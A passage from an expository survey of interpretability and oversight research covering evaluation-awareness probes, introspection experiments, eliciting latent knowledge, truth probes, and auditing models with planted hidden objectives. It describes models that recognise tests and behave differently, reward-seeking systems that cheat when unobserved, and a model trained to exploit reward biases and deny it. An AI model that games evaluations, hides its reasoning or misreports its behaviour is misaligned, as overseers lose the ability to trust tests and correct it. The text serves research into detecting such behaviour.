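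The probe's score for a prompt was at most weakly correlated with whether the model mentioned a test in its response. The correlation was never above 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction. Yet adding the direction to the activations during generation produced more remarks about testing, raising the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the models where this was tried. So a direction can influence what a model says without predicting what it says without that intervention. An evaluator who relies on a model's remarks may miss that it represents the test but doesn't mention it.

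Heidari and colleagues also followed two Olmo 3 models, whose developers published copies from each stage of training. The table shows the share of responses with any sign of awareness, though most of these signs were weak or ambiguous.

| Stage of training | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| After learning to predict text | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After learning from example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
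| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After training to reason | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The probes could already separate tests from real conversations after the first stage. The second stage improved the separation and changed the direction considerably. The later stages left it almost unchanged. So text prediction alone produces a distinction between test-like and ordinary text, but the models hardly ever mention a test until they have learned to act as assistants.

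In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported a steeper rise. During one training run of an OpenAI model, the share of responses that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. The tests and counting methods differ from those for Olmo, so the percentages are not comparable, but both results suggest that a model's remarks about testing can become more common without anyone training for them. A low rate also does not show that a model is unaware of being tested. In 2025, Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem steered the activations of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and moved the rate of such remarks from 17.8% up to 58.0% or down to 0.8%.

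### Can a model report its own states?

A model's information about itself could come entirely from text, or some of it might come directly from the model's own activations. If some does, the model might be able to report its goals or detect when researchers tamper with it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a genuine report of an internal state:

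- The report is accurate.
- It is grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. A model that describes itself as a neural network because its developers trained it to do so is accurate but not grounded.
- The link is internal, so the model doesn't work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- The model represents the state as a state of its own before describing it. An impulse to say "love" that comes out as the word "love" would not count.

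To test this, he recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. This gave a vector for a concept such as dust. He then told a model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, injected the vector, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before using the word, and then identified the concept.

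Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it more agreeable. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 trials suggested awareness of the concept. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says he has only indirect evidence for his fourth criterion.

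Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even this claims too much. In Lindsey's trials, the model's activations were unusual exactly when somebody had altered them, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would do equally well. They therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, but they often reported an injection in these trials too. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

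Singh and colleagues could not run the experiment on Claude, so Claude may be able to tell the difference. They also set a higher standard than Lindsey does. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers got too large would be accurate, grounded and internal, but it would not involve a model thinking about its own states. They argue that researchers have to look at how the network produces its report to tell whether it is following such a rule or thinking about its own states.

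Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, did this for a narrower task. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. They had chosen concepts that worked well, so these figures overstate how well the models do on typical concepts. The models could not locate random vectors of the same size, so they weren't just detecting a large disturbance.

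They traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads. One group, 32 heads in the middle layers, influences whether the model reports a position at all. The other, one or two heads in a later layer, helps choose the position. When the researchers made those later heads attend to a different position, the model most often reported that one. The reports therefore depend on an identifiable mechanism inside the network. This doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspection and Singh and colleagues don't.

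Whether a model can report its own preferences matters more for safety. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters. In one example, Gregor Samsa chooses between washing machines based on hidden preferences, which are weights on noise, price and other features. The models saw only the choices, and the researchers then separately asked them to state the weights.

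A Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its choices. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their descriptions tended to be the opposite of what they did.

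Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a sign of honest reporting in the weights. For 32 pairs of models, they measured the overlap between the weights that mattered for making choices and the weights that mattered for describing them, where 1 means complete overlap. The average was 0.34 for models that described their choices accurately and 0.08 for models that didn't. If this held up in other settings, developers could check whether a model's account of itself came from the same computation as its behaviour, even when they couldn't check the account itself. So far the result concerns preferences that the researchers installed in the models on behalf of invented people, not the models' own goals.

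### What self-location adds to a safety argument

A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, which weakens the test. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model would do something harmful after release, and they have a test that exposes such a model nine times out of ten. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. Now suppose a harmful model would recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever it did. After a pass, the chance would still be about 6%. If it always recognised the test, the chance would stay at 10% even after a pass.

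Evaluators have already run into this problem. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's 2026 documentation in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model often mentioned being tested.

This calculation doesn't raise the 10%, because that figure depends on whether the model has a harmful goal, and knowing that it is a language model under test doesn't give it one. Berglund and colleagues say that the most dangerous cases also require misaligned goals and the ability to plan long-term, and they tested for neither. Brad Pitt looks for the medicine because he already wants to stay alive. An honest model with the same self-knowledge could use it to admit what it doesn't know.

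Ngo and colleagues describe a less demanding route to misbehaviour, in which the motive comes from training. A system that has learned to seek reward might behave as intended most of the time and cheat only when it predicts that nobody will notice. Supervisors who penalise the cheating they catch may then teach it to cheat more subtly. The system needs no plan that extends beyond training, but it does need to care about reward or have habits with the same effect. A system can even behave differently under test without any self-knowledge. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms, simple self-copying programs, that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards.

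Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The steering results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that a model may comply with a harmful request it takes for an exercise when it would have refused a real user. An agent that mistakes a real system for a test can damage it. Whether evaluators see good or bad behaviour in an artificial test, they have to ask whether the model would have done the same in a situation it took to be real.

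Nguyen and colleagues propose using probes to create more authentic tests. Developers could rewrite a test until the probe no longer classified it as a test. But if the probe mainly responds to format, the rewritten tests would look casual, and the model could still recognise them by their content. Before relying on the probe, developers would need to check it on prompts like Devbunova's, where style and purpose vary separately.

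## Reading what a model takes to be true

An evaluator who cannot trust a model's behaviour in a test might try to find out directly what the model takes to be true. If a model has worked out that a camera is broken, that conclusion may be present in its activations even when its answers don't mention it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), named the problem of extracting such conclusions, usually shortened to ELK. It explains the problem with a story about a diamond.

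### The predictor and the reporter

An AI system guards the diamond in a vault full of machinery that no person fully understands. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos people would like. This is like the computer at the dam, except that a learned model replaces the written rules and the score is human approval.

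Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or shows the camera a false picture, gets as good a rating as one that stops the thief. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might fool any number of cameras, and they think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

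To predict correctly that a doctored camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor network has to take the doctoring into account, so the information is probably somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on situations they understand, for example ones where a weak AI is at the controls and its attempts at tampering are obvious. They would then hope that it also answers honestly when they cannot tell what happened.

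Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
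| A thief carries it out in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a false picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only cases like the first two rows, where both reporters give the same answers and so have the same training loss. If people mislabel some of these cases, the human simulator has the lower loss. For example, if they get 10 of 1,000 labels wrong, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches 990.

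Christiano and colleagues describe the difference with Bayes nets, diagrams of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's net has one variable for the diamond's location. The direct translator computes the person's variable from the predictor's by finding the point that holds the diamond, then checks whether that point is inside the vault. The human simulator repeats the person's reasoning from the actions and the footage alone. Real networks surely reason less neatly, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a training method should at least work in this simple case.

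The Alignment Research Center looks for such a method by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that training produces the wrong reporter. *ELK prize results* gives an example. Asked whether the diamond is safe, a human simulator answers "yes" whenever the video looks fine, while a direct translator's answers depend on what really happened, so the builder could reward reporters whose answers vary more. The breaker replies that this could produce a reporter that randomizes its answers, which would vary a lot but have no connection to whether the diamond is safe.

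Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that a language model trained to say what its questioner is most likely to believe would answer "yes" if asked whether it was being completely honest.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still faces this dilemma. It trains a model under evaluators of differing quality, tells it which quality applies, and then in deployment asks for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model extends the pattern to an evaluator it never trained under. But because no ideal evaluator supplies answers during training, a model that learned to satisfy a slightly better human would fit the training data equally well.

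### What world-model findings add

ELK assumes that the predictor "knows" about the diamond in a form that people could recognise. The forum post *core assumptions of elk* treats this assumption as the main starting point for a solution. If the predictor's concepts were different enough from human ones, there might be no natural difference between a translator and a simulator. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, likewise describes the core difficulty as mapping an AI's model of the world to a human's.

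Othello-GPT makes the assumption more plausible, because a probe can read the board state from the network. A network trained only to predict camera footage might represent the diamond's position in the same way. But the Othello researchers could compute the true board and train their probes on it, and nobody can correctly label tampering that people cannot detect. Querying an agent's choices, as Richens and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem either, because it recovers how the environment generally responds to actions, not what has happened in one vault.

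A truth probe therefore has to manage without labels, or learn from easy cases and carry over to hard ones.

### Searching for truth without labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which needs almost no labels. Its starting point is that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The method takes a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from each, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and one in "No" (x⁻). It records a language model's activations for both, and removes the average difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe p, which gives each text a number between 0 and 1, to make this loss as small as possible:

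[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers use a few known answers to decide.

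Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a network other than its knowledge would satisfy these conditions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. Suppose half the questions, chosen at random, come with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". A probe could output 1 for a "Yes" text with "Banana" and for a "No" text with "Shed", and 0 for the other two combinations. For every question, one output is 1 and the other is 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe has classified the questions only by a random word.

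The proof shows only that such a probe could exist. The activations might not contain this combination in a form that a linear probe can read, or training might favour a different probe. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On ordinary prompts, CCS and two other label-free methods recovered the right answers well. When each prompt ended with "Banana" or "Shed", their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. In a substantial number of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, the CCS probe sorted the texts by the added word with 100% accuracy.

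Real datasets don't have random words at the end of every question, so a second experiment used a more natural prompt. It described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and ended with her opinion of the review, either "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", chosen at random. The methods now recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's real sentiment. In a further version, the prompt described her general attitude once and never stated her view of a particular text. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts that attitude concerned.

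Alice's case is close to the human simulator. In the prompt, the speaker copies Alice, so her opinion is also the best guess about the next part of the text. Representing what somebody will say helps a language model predict text, so a probe that tracks this has found something real in the network. But someone who used the probe to check whether a statement was true would get Alice's opinion instead. When the training data contain a widespread mistake, the probe may track what people in general would say.

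Farquhar and colleagues added the distractions deliberately, and CCS usually worked without them. But a person using the method on a new question cannot tell whether truth is the most prominent feature of the activations. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in more sophisticated label-free methods, because any structure in a model's own knowledge may also be present in its representation of someone else's knowledge. The consistency condition may also contribute little to CCS's performance. Scott Emmons calculated from the results of Burns and colleagues that a simpler method, which takes the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most, is 97–98% as effective.

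### Learning from easy questions

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the alternative, training on easy questions. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". On sums, Bob accepts a result if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 13 + 24 = 47 true and 13 + 24 = 37 false. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 quirky models.

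The researchers then trained probes on activations from Alice's prompts and ran them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the right answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to read either one. In Bob's prompts they differ, because the model's output is wrong. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of texts like those in CCS, recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers they carried over less predictably from Alice's prompts to Bob's, presumably because those layers prepare the model's output.

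In a harder test, closer to the vault case, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and ran them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The table shows the average share of the gap that each method recovered.

| Method | Training examples | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Difference between the average "true" and "false" activations, on pairs | Alice's easy questions | 72% |
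| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, Bob's included | 15% |

The best probe reached an AUROC of just under 0.8, in a gap that runs from 0.53, hardly better than guessing, to 0.87. It recovered between 40% and 92% of the gap depending on the subject, leaving out two sets where the gap was too small to measure. CCS did worst when it was trained on all the questions at once, the way its inventors intended it to be used. Bob's prompts contain two prominent yes-or-no properties, the truth and Bob's opinion, and the CCS loss does not distinguish between them.

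This is good evidence that a network can still represent the right answer while it gives a wrong one. It does not settle the reporter dilemma, because Alice is right in every example. A probe that read "what Alice would say" would pass all of these tests but be wrong in the vault, where even Alice sees only the doctored video. Using linear probes helps, because they are too simple to reproduce a person's reasoning from a video. This rules out the human simulator as Christiano and colleagues imagined it. But a linear probe can still pick up a human's likely conclusion if the network has already computed it, as the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues suggest that language models do.

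Mallen and colleagues also tried checking only whether the model had reached its answer in the usual way, without trying to recover the right answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* develops this idea for the vault. The predictor normally expects to see a diamond because diamonds stay where they are. When someone has doctored the camera, it expects to see one for a different reason. If researchers could explain the normal predictions from the network's weights, they could flag any prediction that needed a different explanation.

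In the quirky models, Mallen and colleagues used a much cruder signal. They collected the probe's output at every layer, learned the usual pattern from Alice's easy questions, and measured how far each new example deviated from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, though the detector was built without any examples of Bob's errors. Part of that success may come from Bob's name being unfamiliar. The detector also shows only that something is unusual, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be hard to set a threshold that catches untruthful answers without also flagging honest answers to hard questions.

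### Reading a whole situation

A truth probe checks one statement at a time, and somebody has to think of the statement. In 2024, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt proposed propositional probes, which assemble a description of the situation. Given "Maria is a baker. Tom is a pilot", one set of probes identifies the people and the occupations. Another step pairs Maria with baker and Tom with pilot by comparing the words' activations in a subspace where words that belong together have similar activations. This produces a list of propositions, such as WorksAs(Maria, baker), that a program can compare with the model's answers. Feng and colleagues reported that the propositions could remain correct when an instruction hidden in the prompt made the model answer wrongly. Researchers have to choose the kinds of proposition beforehand, so the list would include "the camera shows a false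 picture" only if somebody had already thought of it.

The method depends on the network storing the state as it processes its input. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that language models may not store the state when it keeps changing. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, describe several changes ("Put the watch into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2.") and end with "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes on the activations at the final "the". Global probes had to identify which box each object was in, while local probes only had to detect whether an object was in the box named at the end of the prompt.

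For the objects mentioned in the prompt, the global probes on CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3 accuracy (guessing gives about 0.12), while the local probes reached nearly 0.9 (guessing gives 0.5). The model apparently collects the information about one box once that box is specified, rather than keeping an up-to-date list of all seven. It gathers the relevant statements in parallel, and the researchers did not find it working through the changes one at a time in successive layers.

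When the model reads "Remove the jar", it seems to attach a tag to "jar" that makes it less likely to write the word at all, wherever the jar is supposed to be. This is far from storing a record of what each box contains. Such a tag should cause mistakes when, for example, one box loses its jar and another still has one. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several kinds of failure, confirmed them in the model's answers, and partly fixed the problem by cancelling the tag.

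This contrasts with Othello-GPT, whose board can be read after every move. The difference may come from what each network has to predict. In Othello, the legal moves depend on the whole board at every step, so keeping the board up to date always helps. In the box task, nothing depends on Box 5 until someone asks about it, and the model can look back at the text then. Tang and colleagues suspect it also matters that their sentences name every object that moves, which makes copying easy. They could have missed a state that was spread over many words or stored in a form that linear probes don't detect.

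This limits passive monitoring as a method of oversight. If nobody has asked where the diamond is, the network may have no stored answer for a probe to read, even if it could compute one immediately. A reporter that queries the network could still succeed, because the query triggers the computation. But the answer depends partly on the wording, and evaluators have to know which question to ask.

### Letting a network do the reading

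Trained decoders let researchers ask open-ended questions. In their work on split personality training, Dietz, Wale and colleagues mention two examples, LatentQA, from 2024, and activation oracles, from Adam Karvonen and colleagues.

Both train a language model to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, so nobody has to train a new probe for each property. But such a decoder is a reporter in the ELK sense. It learns from questions whose answers its trainers know, and it could score well on those questions either by translating the activations or by guessing what a sensible person would infer from them.

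The word lists in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* need no such training. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations would alter the model's words, and average the results over 1,000 prompts. The average is a fixed linear map that turns any activation into a ranked list of words. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the list at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

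Interventions confirm that the model uses what the lists contain. The researchers asked it to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced the representation of its chosen item with that of another. When they used the method's own directions, the new item appeared in the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. They then split ordinary representations of the concepts into the part that the method covers and the remainder. Swapping the covered part succeeded in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainder in 5%, although the remainder made up about 93% of the representation.

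The researchers trained two models to misbehave. The lists included "reward" and "bias" for a model that had learned to exploit the biases of the system that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" for one disposed to write malicious code. When Claude was being tested, "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared, and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. An evaluator could use the lists to find tests that the model has recognised as tests.

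A word's presence on the list doesn't show what the model believes, however. "Theft" might appear because the model has concluded that a theft took place, is considering the possibility, or has ruled it out. Telling the model to ignore a concept while it copied a text made that concept appear more often than giving no instruction. The method also misses information that the model uses but isn't ready to report. When the model predicted that the next word would be an adjective, "adjective" appeared on the list only if the researchers asked about the part of speech.

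Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He writes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that he is persuaded models have a space for intermediate results. He expects the method to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and would use it mainly to generate hypotheses for auditors to check.

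### Auditing models with hidden knowledge

Evaluators can test these methods on models whose secrets they already know. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. One such bias was a supposed preference for answers that mention a country's population in brackets. Because the biases are fictional, an outside reader cannot tell that such an answer is an attempt to gain reward.

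Dietz and colleagues trained an extra set of weights, an adapter, that stays off while the model answers, so training it cannot change the model's normal behaviour. They then switch it on and ask for an honest review of the answer that ends in "pass" or "fail". They trained the adapter on examples of misbehaviour such as flattery and invented statistics, but not on examples of the fictional biases.

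| Reviewer | Bad answers caught | Good answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The best split-personality reviewer | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The comparison with ordinary Llama matters most for the reporter dilemma, because a reviewer that judged only as a sensible outsider would do about as well as ordinary Llama. The split-personality reviewer did far better and often named the particular bias, so it must draw on something the trained model had learned. This is probably the clearest case so far of a trained reporter giving information that its trainers' examples did not contain.

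It is less clear that the reviewer reads what the model was thinking when it answered. In the version with the best results, the reviewer rereads the original conversation with weights altered by the adapter. Another version leaves the model's original activations untouched, but its overall accuracy was 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data, compared with 96.0% for the best version. Knowledge of the biases may be stored in the weights, so a reviewer could use it to recognise a bad answer whether or not the model had that bias "in mind". Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of several review prompts.

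The false alarms would also matter in practice. The test used equal numbers of good and bad answers. If only one answer in a hundred were bad, the reviewer would flag about 97 of the 100 bad answers in a set of 10,000 and about 465 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods for eliciting secret knowledge on three kinds of model. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows an encoded instruction but refuses to reveal it. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. Each model applied its secret about as well as an ordinary model that had the information in its prompt. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret from each method's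 output.

Methods that read the activations consistently helped the auditor, but the most effective methods did not use activations. The best was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Asking the model to write the user's side of the conversation also worked well, perhaps because training taught the assistant character to be secretive and this did not fully carry over to other characters. These text-based methods are useful to outside evaluators, who usually cannot access a company's model weights. However, these models had only learned to refuse direct questions, and a developer or a training process could also teach a model to resist prefilling.

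Planted secrets may be easier to find than secrets that a model acquires by itself. Training a model on a few hundred examples about one topic can leave traces of that topic throughout its activations, even on unrelated text. For two of their models, Cywiński and colleagues mixed ten times as many ordinary conversations into the training data so that methods based on activations would not look better than they are. This removes one artefact, but it cannot reproduce a secret that developed gradually over a long training run, mixed in with many other things the model learned, in a model that had benefited from hiding it. Bob's errors in the quirky models and the invented biases in the audited Llama are artificial in the same way. Success on such models shows that a method can work, but the success rate is weak evidence of how well it would do on a real case.

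### When a reading counts as a belief

Before we attribute anything to a model, we need to know that the information came from the model and not from the probe. Mitchell raised this worry about Othello-GPT, since a strong probe might replay the game itself. Jin and Rinard (2024) propose a test in *Latent Causal Probing*. They trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The model saw the robot's starting and final positions but not the intermediate ones, which they then trained probes to read.

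Jin and Rinard then imagine that the programming language had worked differently, for example with "turn left" and "turn right" exchanged. A probe that works out the meaning entirely by itself from the list of commands should learn the altered rules as easily as the real ones. If the probe is more accurate for the real rules, some of that accuracy must come from the model. They prove that this inference is valid as long as the altered rules are at least as easy to probe for under the same conditions. They found that the probe was more accurate for the real rules, including for new sequences of actions. The test requires researchers to know the real rules and to invent alternatives, which is simple for a toy language and hard for the world that ordinary text describes.

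Even information that comes from the model may not be something the model believes. In 2024, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for counting a representation as a belief. It should be accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers. It should be coherent, so that, for example, a statement and its negation don't both come out as true. It should be uniform, meaning that the same way of reading it works across different subjects. And the model should use it, so that changing the representation changes what the model does.

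A probe that detects the word "Banana" satisfies CCS's negation rule perfectly, so coherence is not enough by itself. A test of uniformity would have exposed that probe, because it is useless on any text without the added word. The quirky models provide some evidence of uniformity, since probes transferred from easy questions to hard ones and from Alice's prompts to Bob's. But each model learned only one subject, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether one probe would work for all subjects.

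Use is a hard criterion to apply because a network may use different representations for different purposes. When Claude read a Spanish passage and researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its workspace, it answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it continued the passage in Spanish. It seems wrong to say simply that the model believed the passage was French, or that it didn't. An evaluator could predict its answers from the workspace but would have to look elsewhere to predict its continuation.

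The conditions also fail to distinguish the two reporters that ELK needs to tell apart, the direct translator and the human simulator. Accuracy can be checked only on questions that people can answer, and on those the two reporters agree. The use condition doesn't separate them either. Suppose we change the predictor's activations in an easy case until the reporter answers that the diamond is gone. If the reporter is a translator, the predicted video should now show an empty pedestal. If it is a simulator, the video must also have changed, because a simulator bases its answer on the video.

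A measurement that the people who label the training answers never see might distinguish a translator from a simulator. Suppose the predictor also forecasts the weight on the pedestal. If the reporter is a translator, changing what it reads should change the forecast weight as well as the picture. If it is a simulator, only the picture need change. This test would work for the same reason that the fictional biases worked for Dietz and colleagues, because the reporter has to get right something that its trainers' labels could not have taught it. The test also requires a scale that the thief has not tampered with.

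## When a model's concepts do not match ours

A scale under the diamond would help only if the predictor represented something like weight and something like a diamond. A probe tests for a property that a person chose beforehand, so it can miss knowledge that a model represents in other terms. This happened with Othello-GPT, even though its world has only 64 squares and a few rules.

### Two descriptions of one square

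*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports that linear probes for black, white and empty squares read 75.0% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 61.8% for guessing the most common content of each square. On the same network, linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reached 99.6%, where "mine" means black at odd-numbered steps of the game and white at even-numbered steps.

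Suppose square E6 holds a black disc that nobody flips for several turns. Its colour stays the same, but its label alternates between "mine" and "theirs". Anyone who knows whether the step is odd or even can convert one description into the other.

| Step | Colour of the disc on E6 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Black | Mine |
| Odd | White | Theirs |
| Even | Black | Theirs |
| Even | White | Mine |

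A linear probe cannot make this conversion. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be 1 at odd steps and −1 at even steps. The disc is black when m × t = 1. If the activations contain m and t but not their product, a linear probe must compute a score am + bt + c that is positive in both black rows of the table and negative in both white rows. The scores are a + b + c and −a − b + c for the black rows, and −a + b + c and a − b + c for the white rows. Each pair adds up to 2c, which cannot be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can combine m and t, which explains why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

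The network's labels, "mine" and "theirs", suit its task better than our labels do because they make the rule for legal moves the same for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) makes this argument, and reports that linear probes for these labels were 90.8% accurate at the first layer and 99.5% accurate at the last.

The network also uses these labels. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added a single vector for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations at each layer, the average number of errors on the edited boards fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with Li and colleagues' gradient-descent edits.

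The conversion was easy to find because the researchers knew the game. They could compute the true board, they knew that the players take turns, and there were few other descriptions to try. Someone who had the same move sequences but had never heard of Othello would not have known there was a board to label. Even someone who had worked out the colours might have concluded from a probe with 75% accuracy that the network tracked them only roughly.

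Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg warn about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and give an example from physics. The gravitational force between two objects depends on the square of the distance between them. A neuron that stored the squared distance would look like an awkward, nonlinear representation of distance, even though the force is calculated from the squared distance.

### Goals that lose their meaning

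A model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to represent the world. Ontology identification means finding how those concepts correspond to human ones. The direct translator that Christiano and colleagues hope for would have to find how the model's concepts correspond to our concept of the diamond.

An older version of the problem concerns an agent's own goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for when an agent adopts new concepts in which its original goal may have no clear meaning. Suppose programmers teach an agent classical physics and tell it to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal will refer to things that its new model of the world may not contain.

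Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which have the same meaning whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it. An agent with such a goal might tamper with its own sensors, as the system guarding the diamond might tamper with the camera.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. Let U give a score to each state in the old ontology, and let φ turn each state in the new ontology into a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then score a new state s by averaging U over φ(s). To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let us use either model in place of the other. If we translate a state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we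 should get nearly the same prediction as the new model's. The two models should also make matching predictions about what the agent will see.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor it believes has four squares. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five. In the best of ten runs, the translation matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives a score of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, as we would hope.

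Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, its scores for the five new squares would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so it would go to the fourth. That is correct if the programmer meant "next to the right end" but wrong if they meant "third from the left". These were the same place in the old corridor, so we cannot tell from the original goal which one the programmer meant. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

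### What fails without a simple translation

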